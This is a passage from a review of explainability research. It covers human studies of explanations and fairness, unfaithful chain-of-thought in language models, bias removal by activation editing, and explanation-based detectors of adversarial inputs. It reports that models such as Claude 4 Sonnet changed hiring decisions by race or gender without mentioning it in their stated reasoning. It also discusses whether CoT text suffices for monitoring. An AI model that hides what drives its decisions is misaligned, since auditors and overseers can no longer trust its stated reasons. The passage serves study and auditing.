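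Every worker saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of them worked better than none. Race was decisive in only 23 of about a thousand test cases, but Dodge and colleagues made sure that each worker saw two of these. Someone who looked at six cases at random would have only about one chance in eight of seeing any. An auditor who reads explanations one at a time could easily miss this kind of unfairness, even if each explanation is clear.

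Unfairness is even harder to recognize when a model relies on a proxy for a trait such as gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. They assigned a gender to each borrower in real loan records so that women repaid less often than men, then trained models that picked up this pattern. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw a university instead, and their model marked down applicants from women's colleges. Each participant judged five men and five women with the model's predictions on screen. The model predicted that three of the men but only two of the women would repay on time.

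Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The models were simple weighted sums, so the charts accurately showed each feature's contribution. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the system was fair across genders. When the profiles listed gender, the charts lowered this rating by 0.89 points. When the profiles listed university, the charts made no significant difference (the rating rose by 0.11).

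In the university version, the evidence of bias was on the screen, but participants had to know which colleges were for women and make the connection. Some participants who saw the charts instead took them as evidence of how good the colleges were. One explained a prediction of late payment by writing "The applicant didn't go to a good college", and another approved of an applicant because "the university is listed as a good one". Participants without charts relied more on their own impressions of the colleges.

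People can also judge two models very differently when both make the same errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short online biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six errors matched stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

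A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw the biographies with job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband". The highlights were real LIME explanations of two models, one trained only on job-related words and the other only on gendered ones. Schoeffer and colleagues picked biographies on which the two models agreed.

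On a five-point scale, participants who saw job-related words highlighted rated the system's fairness 3.53 on average, and those who saw gendered words highlighted rated it 2.54. The questions were mostly about the system's procedures, so anyone who objects to any use of gender can defend the lower rating. But on these biographies, the two models treated women professors equally badly. Participants who trusted the job-related highlights made much the same mistake as an auditor who takes a zero attribution to gender as proof that a model is fair.

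### Noticing a problem and deciding well

Goyal and colleagues also found that the charts made participants' decisions less fair. When the profiles listed gender, the acceptance rate for women was 13 percentage points lower among participants with charts than among those without, while the rate for men did not change significantly. When the profiles listed university, the drop for women was 7 points. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by dividing women's acceptance rate by men's, so 1 means equal rates. The charts lowered this ratio by 0.13 in the gender version and 0.10 in the university version.

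The result for gender is more surprising, because those participants recognised the bias and rated the model as less fair, yet followed it more closely when it turned women down. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people to rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them. Some participants wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to accept her or remain neutral. The charts also raised the accuracy of decisions by 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. This benefit is doubtful, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, so rejecting more women counted as more accurate.

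In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, participants who gave the system the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, against 31% for those who gave it the highest. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, puts the difference in override rates between job-related and gendered highlights at 4.5 percentage points. But participants who distrusted the system rejected its right and wrong recommendations in the same proportion as everyone else. Average accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57%.

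The gendered highlights nevertheless made error rates for women and men more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants mistook fewer women professors for teachers and more men. With job-related highlights the gap grew. The gendered highlights did not make participants better at spotting bad advice, and the smaller gap depended on a model whose errors all followed the stereotype. If the model's advice had been even-handed, the same overrides could have created a gap.

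An explanation that revealed the use of gender led to fewer loans for women in one study, but to more women being recognised as professors in the other. The design of the explanations may account for the difference. Goyal and colleagues' charts showed gender beside ordinary considerations such as occupation and the size of the loan, so a participant who disapproved of using gender could still find reasons to agree with the model. One participant accepted a prediction that a woman would pay late, because other factors also counted against her. The gendered words highlighted in the biographies offered few such reasons, because they came from a vocabulary chosen to predict gender. Neither study tested this directly.

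### Irrelevant detail

In both of these experiments, the explanations at least accurately described what the model had used. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested how people respond to accurate but irrelevant information. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that encourages trust without telling the reader anything useful about the model.

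Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, using records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. This rule was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in every group had passed, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's grades and other characteristics with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar past candidates.

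Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the other two groups. They also had a higher rate of wrongly following it, 89.3% against 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those with the least information, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. The group with the least information rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, general bias or ethics.

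Twelve of the 28 participants with the least information raised a problem with race or gender in their comments, a larger share than in either of the other groups. No participant fully identified the rule. Three partly identified it, for example by naming race together with family income, which the model did not use. In 19 comments, participants explicitly described the model as fair.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender. Their study tests the effect of irrelevant detail, so its results aren't evidence against faithful attributions. Goyal and colleagues found that a faithful chart helped people notice the use of gender, and a chart for this model would have had only two visible bars, one for race and one for gender. The profiles of similar candidates could also have revealed the model's rule, but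 they showed how those people had actually done in the exam instead of what the model had predicted. Since most Black men had passed, this hid the fact that the model predicted they would all fail.

The experiment was small, and each participant had only eight predictions from which to infer a rule. Still, nothing on the screen was false, and real explanations often include the kind of material that was added. A reader who judges an explanation by how detailed it is can become more confident in a discriminatory model than a reader who has seen almost nothing.

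### Telling people about the bias

People who don't notice that a model is biased can be told. After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all of them that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US law treats as a warning sign of discrimination. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

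Among participants who had the charts and the full information about colleges, the fairness rating fell by 0.66 points, the acceptance rate for women rose by 10 percentage points, and the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.16. Participants who received the same information without charts also lowered their fairness ratings, by 0.42 points, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew about the bias but couldn't tell which predictions it had affected.

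This is weak evidence that charts and disclosure work well together, because the charts had made decisions less fair and the disclosure did little more than reverse that effect. Participants who had both reached a ratio only 0.03 higher than those who had neither, which is not a significant difference. No group judged the second set of applicants without disclosure, so part of the change may have come from practice, or from the survey questions about fairness that everyone answered between the two sets. Some participants deferred to the model anyway, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

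*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from showing people a model's bias. The 48 participants, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole. The researchers took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and attributed each one to Black men, Black women, white men and white women, so that race and sex did not predict who would reoffend. Every participant made decisions alone, with the model's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a chart of the model's racial bias, in varying order.

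To control what participants saw, Daish and colleagues simulated the recommendations instead of using a real model, and produced the bias charts with a random number generator. Half the recommendations were right and half were wrong, while half the charts showed low bias and half showed high bias. The study therefore can't show whether people notice a model that really is unfair. At most, it can show that displaying bias makes people more even-handed.

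Accuracy was nearly the same in all three conditions, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%. Daish and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates. This gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. The researchers conclude that the charts reduced bias.

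Chance could have produced all of this decline, because luck tends to create smaller gaps when people make more decisions, and participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Daish and colleagues averaged the size of each person's gap, ignoring its direction, so gaps that arise by luck don't cancel out. One extra lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points when a person judges four candidates of each race, but by only about 6 points when they judge sixteen of each.

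It is possible to calculate how large the gap would be for people with no bias at all. Suppose that a person is right with probability *p* about every candidate and judges *m* candidates of each race. Her expected absolute gap is then approximately

$$E\,|\text{gap}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{4\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi\, m}}$$

For *p* = 0.6, this comes to about 28, 20 and 14 points in the three conditions. The approximation is slightly too high when *m* is small, so the table gives exact values from the binomial distribution.

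| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 26.7 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 13.7 |

An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show gaps at least as large as those reported. The gap by sex shrank by almost exactly as much as the gap by race, even though the charts covered only race and nobody had mentioned sex bias to the participants. This is what one would expect if the number of decisions caused both gaps to shrink.

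Daish and colleagues considered the unequal numbers before the study by running a simulation with artificial data, and found that the variability introduced by the design was not statistically significant. But they don't report how large the simulated gaps were, and their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They used absolute gaps because one participant's bias against Black candidates could otherwise cancel out another's against white candidates. That concern is reasonable, but they could have addressed it by giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition, or by comparing the results with the gap expected from chance.

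Participants' decisions to deny parole were also correct more often with the charts (62.8%) than when they worked alone (45.3%). This difference too may come from the small number of decisions. Half of the candidates reoffended, and participants working alone were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of their pooled denials must have been correct. The average of 45.3% is probably so low because some participants denied parole to very few candidates, or to none, which happens more easily with eight cases than with 32. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts, and they correctly identified the group the bias disadvantaged only 60% of the time.

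An auditor who only wants to know which group is worst off may not need an explanation of the model. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard of fairness measures built for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows, for example, how often the system suggests a vacancy to members of each group compared with the average, and whether similar candidates get the same result. A weighted score combines four such measures. The data were artificial and contained known biases by age, gender and language fluency.

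After a tutorial, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard for about 17 minutes on average. They chose an attribute and named the group they thought experienced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the correct group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and only four clearly named a wrong group. The employees did no better than the job seekers. The study had no comparison group with feature attributions, so it can't show that group measures work better than explanations.

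Most participants found the disadvantaged group without understanding the fairness measures well. The median score on a comprehension test was 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards, and test scores did not predict who would find the right group. Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard makes it easy to see which groups score worst, so a user can answer correctly without knowing what the groups' scores mean. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the dashboard had a correlation of 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness measures, but only 0.26 with their test scores.

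This lack of understanding matters more when the task is to find out why a group does badly. Participants also had to name another attribute that might have contributed to the bias they had found. The dashboard included a diagram designed for this task, which showed how the attributes were related, but only ten of the 70 participants used it to look for a cause. Seven participants called the diagram the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for this task.

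## Do a language model's stated reasons or its internal workings reveal its biases?

Language models often state their reasons before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought (CoT). These reasons can influence the answer because the model continues from its own words, but they are not necessarily a record of how it decided. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

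But a model can also use information without writing about it. The name on a résumé might change a hiring decision even though the stated reasoning discusses only experience and qualifications. An auditor who read only that reasoning would miss the bias.

### Changing one cue

To test whether a model's stated reasons reveal its biases, researchers give it the same case twice, changing only one cue, such as the applicant's name. If the decision changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention the cue. Repeating this over many cases shows whether the cue pushes decisions in one direction and how often the reasons mention it.

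*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) includes an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet received the same résumé for an IT job at Meta under two names, Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). The model recommended an interview for Williams and rejected Baker. Both times it listed about 20 years of experience and an engineering degree as strengths, and a military background and an unpolished résumé as concerns. It concluded that the strengths outweighed the concerns for Williams, and the reverse for Baker. It didn't mention race or gender in either case.

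Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They wrote similar questions that differed in a biasing cue, and found that the cue could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In one task, they asked the model to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation. They added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, which models could use to justify a choice that depended on a stereotype. As *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, such results rule out the simple view that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

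### Measuring omissions concept by concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to every concept in a question. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

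For each concept *C* in a question *x*, Matton and colleagues measure how much the model's answers change when the concept takes another value:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *c* is the original value, *c′* is each of the *n* alternatives in turn, and *P*(*Y*) gives the probabilities of the possible answers. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers also measure how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measures across the concepts in a question, so a score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

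They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each question. The table gives average faithfulness, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

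The intervals are too wide to rank the models with confidence, and a single score can also leave out details that matter to an auditor. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the tasks the men were doing, which had almost no effect (0.03). The effect of wealth reflected caution more than prejudice, because GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose when it knew the men's wealth and often chose the man who was asking for help when it didn't. GPT-3.5 scored higher overall than GPT-4o, but its explanations more often left out the influence of a social bias.

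### Biases that nobody listed in advance

Both of these tests require someone to choose the cues or concepts to examine. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes concepts that might affect decisions, such as religion or a formal writing style. The system then produces two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the concept and one that downplays or removes it, and the model under test decides on both.

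A concept counts as an unmentioned bias if decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other and no more than 30% of the responses in the changed pairs cite the concept as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three tasks.

| Task | Applicants favoured | Models affected | Difference in acceptance rate (points) |
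|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English speakers | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

All the gender and race biases favoured women and minorities. The hiring task covered only software engineering, so the biases could favour other groups in other jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and leave the auditor to decide which are unfair. For example, a bank might defend a preference for formal writing, but not a preference for a particular religion.

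Religion affected Claude Sonnet 4, which approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the applicant belonged to a minority faith, or about 92 more over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The reported p-value (9.15 × 10⁻⁷) implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority faith and 130 against it. Many of these changes therefore had some other cause, such as chance or the rewording, and in those cases the model may have been right not to cite religion. The test gives strong evidence about the model's behaviour over many applications, but it can't show that a particular explanation omitted the real cause.

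To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. It can still miss a bias that the first language model doesn't propose.

Models also differ in how often they mention such cues. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related concept in 6% of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar contrast when they added misleading content to school maths problems. The content made a previously correct answer wrong about equally often for GPT-4o (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.2%), but GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned it in 13% of cases and Claude's in 75%. How often a model mentions a cue is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the cue affects it.

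Reasoning at length does not reliably make decisions fairer either. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared the decisions of three open models with and without reasoning, on pairs of cases that should have received the same answer. Reasoning created about five times as many new biased pairs as it resolved. In one example the reasoning text contained gender bias, so an auditor can sometimes catch a bias by reading it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in which languages and hobbies still hinted at ethnicity and gender. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and made it worse in some models. Telling a model to ignore names and gender may not work either. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study with Japanese résumés, five models continued to favour women after such an instruction.

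### Incomplete or misleading?

Some researchers think that these tests make stated reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that no short text can list everything that influenced a large network, so an explanation may be incomplete without being false. They inserted hints into questions for three small models, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then took the reasoning that left it out and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

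Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This standard is lenient, since a mention rate of about 13% per response would meet it. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. An auditor can still read several responses to a suspicious case instead of one. But if an explanation leaves out the influence of the applicant's gender, the auditor will miss the bias even if the rest is accurate.

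In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the test is whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. Other language models served as observers. They saw one of a model's answers and guessed its answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The gain is the share of their errors that the explanation removes:

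$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that its explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack.

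However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. In an income-prediction task, however, changing a person's sex, race or age made almost no difference to the likelihood of a badly misleading explanation, while changing their education made one about 1.4 times as likely.

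METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also defends stated reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its experiments suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks with many steps. According to a comment on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, omissions have appeared mainly where the hidden part of the reasoning is very short, such as noticing a hint, but a model would have to write out a long and difficult plan.

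This defence is plausible for monitoring complex misbehaviour, but it does little to reassure someone checking for bias, because a model doesn't need to write out steps to react to a name. Karvonen and Marks draw the same distinction, and suggest that models can easily produce plausible reasons after the fact when screening résumés.

### Removing a concept from the network

Researchers can also look for the concept inside the model. Each layer of a network represents a text as lists of numbers called activations. To find a direction for gender, researchers run the network on texts about men and texts about women, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Karvonen and Marks rescale the result to give a direction *u* of length one. They then move every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

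$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

The inner product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along the direction. If this position averages 4 for texts about men and 0 for texts about women, every résumé's activation ends up at 2, and its components at right angles to the direction stay the same.

This method requires people to choose a concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. This second network learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to repair a classifier of professions. They had trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender.

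The researchers identified 67 features that influenced the classifier's predictions and inspected the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
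|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier's outputs matched a person's gender only slightly more often than chance, and it performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers found the fault without biographies of male nurses or female professors. But the network was tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters, and it only had to tell two professions apart.

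### Hiring decisions before and after editing

Karvonen and Marks tried their method on larger models and a more realistic task. The models decided whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With short, simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models. When they added a description of Meta and its culture, the models favoured Black candidates by up to 11 points (in Mistral Small 24B) and also favoured women over men. After editing, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

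The edit also worked when the résumé signalled race only through a college. Some candidates belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others to one from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the edit removed most of the difference using a direction learned from other texts.

The researchers examined the stated reasoning of commercial models, whose internals they couldn't edit. In settings where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o made biased decisions, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black candidates for interviews more often than white candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race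 or gender, and none of its reasoning acknowledged this.

As a side effect, editing lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate in the realistic setting also rose by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing a gap between two groups of equal size moves the average by at most half the gap. Even gaps of 12 points for both race and gender would explain a rise of only about 12 points, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

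### What an internal signal can establish

Other attempts to remove bias this way have had less success. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in two Gemma-2 models that responded to "African American" in hospital notes, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they boosted it, the models judged far more patients to be at risk of becoming belligerent, and never gave race as a reason. Removing the feature helped in the simple task of inventing a patient with cocaine abuse. The smaller model originally described a Black patient 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

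In more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from clinical notes, removing several race features had almost no effect, but telling the model to disregard race reduced the bias in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks the network mixes race with medical concepts, so no small set of features contains it. Karvonen and Marks may have had better results partly because they edited every layer, although Ahsan and Wallace saw no improvement when they extended their edit to five layers.

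An internal representation of race, like a large attribution to race, doesn't prove that a model discriminates. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white Americans. The model treated both groups equally, but its activations differed between them. When the researchers added 5 to 40 times the average difference to the activations at certain layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. They conclude that auditors should test a model's internals as well as its outputs. However, the reversals show only that the difference could change decisions if something amplified it, not that it does so in ordinary use.

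Experiments that edit a model's internals also need controls. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of medical triage, suppressing concepts related to a hazard disrupted 53.2% of a model's correct detections, but suppressing random concepts disrupted 61.7%. The disruption is therefore weak evidence that the hazard-related concepts played a special role. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others. An auditor who measured only the targeted bias would miss this.

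As with simpler models, most auditors can start by changing the input and comparing the decisions, since this requires no access to the network and doesn't depend on what the model writes. Reading the model's stated reasoning takes little effort and may suggest other cues to test, but if the reasoning doesn't mention race or gender, that is no evidence that the model ignores them. Internal methods are worth the extra work when a developer has found a bias that instructions don't remove, or when the available data can't separate the intended signal from the unwanted one, as with the professors and nurses.

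## Can explanations reveal that an input has been tampered with?

An adversarial example changes a model's output while hardly changing the picture, so the explanation of that output has to change too. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a car so that a network's score for "cat" rises from 0.01 to 0.95. SHAP values add up to the score minus a fixed average, so the values for "cat" must add up to 0.94 more than before.

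But a security engineer doesn't have the original photograph. She has to tell the explanation of an altered car from the explanation of a genuine cat, and the total doesn't help because both pictures get a high score. An unusual pattern, such as evidence for "cat" scattered over the whole image, may reveal the alteration. A heat map might help her notice a sticker on a stop sign, but if the attacker has changed every pixel a little, there is nothing so obvious to highlight. The main detectors of this kind therefore use software to look for unusual patterns.

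### Three detectors

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, reasoned that a small alteration can change fragile patterns in an image but not sturdy ones, such as a car's wheels. An altered image should therefore show an odd mixture of evidence. Their detector works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary images, and alter some of them with a variety of known attacks.
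2. Compute SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, instead of for the pixels, and do this for every class the network can choose. With 64 neurons and ten classes, each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers.
3. Train a second network to tell the signatures of ordinary images from those of altered ones.
4. Compute the signature of each new image and let the second network classify it.

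In one example, ordinary car images had signatures with five distinctive rows. When a car image was altered so that the network classified it as a cat, its signature kept two of these rows and gained part of a patch typical of cats.

The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured its AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random ordinary one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The detector's AUC was about 0.97 on both collections, and it stayed there on attacks that they had left out of its training. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, which they left to future work.

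Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler attribution. They remove one input value at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here *f<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of the predicted class *c*, and *x*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the image with value *i* set to zero. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it gets 3,072 attributions. Yang and colleagues found that the attributions are more spread out for altered images. They suggest that attacks tend to move an image into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects. The detector raises an alarm if the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the attributions exceeds a threshold.

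This simple version fails when an altered image makes the network very confident. Yang and colleagues noticed that neurons in the middle layers still show signs of uncertainty then. The full version therefore measures the spread of the attributions for many of these neurons and combines the results using weights learned from examples of ordinary and altered images.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add random noise to the input and measure how much the prediction and the explanation change:

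$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x') - Z(x)\rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert_1$$

*Z* gives the network's raw scores for all classes, IG gives the attributions from Integrated Gradients, and *x′* is the noisy copy. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The detector compares both numbers with thresholds learned from 5,000 ordinary inputs. Noise affected altered images more than ordinary ones on MNIST but less on CIFAR-10, so a large change can indicate tampering in one dataset and an ordinary image in another. Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level that best detected known attacks, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the attack.

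The table shows results against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard way of making adversarial examples. The last column gives the share of altered images each detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unaltered images. The two studies set up the attack differently, so only rows for the same detector can be compared.

| Detector | Images | Network | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
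|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.995 | 86% |
| ML-LOO | CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 0.967 | 33% |
| ML-LOO | CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% |
| PASA | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.98 | 82% |
| PASA | CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.82 | 7% |

The detector missed 93% of the altered images at this threshold, despite its high AUC of 0.958. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

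Results also vary with the attack. PASA's average AUC over 14 attack settings ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the images and the network, but its AUC against one weak attack on a large image network was only 0.37, worse than guessing. Bhusal and colleagues also tested a reduced version of ML-LOO, which used only the final output, had no altered images to learn from, and used Integrated Gradients in place of the original attributions. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.51 with one network and 0.61 with another. This suggests that the spread of attributions alone is a weak signal, although it was not a fair test of the full method.

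*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies SHAP signatures to network traffic and reports much better detection than an earlier method on a standard benchmark. All these detectors learn what is normal from the neural network they protect, so they rely on that network having no planted backdoor.

### When altered inputs are rare

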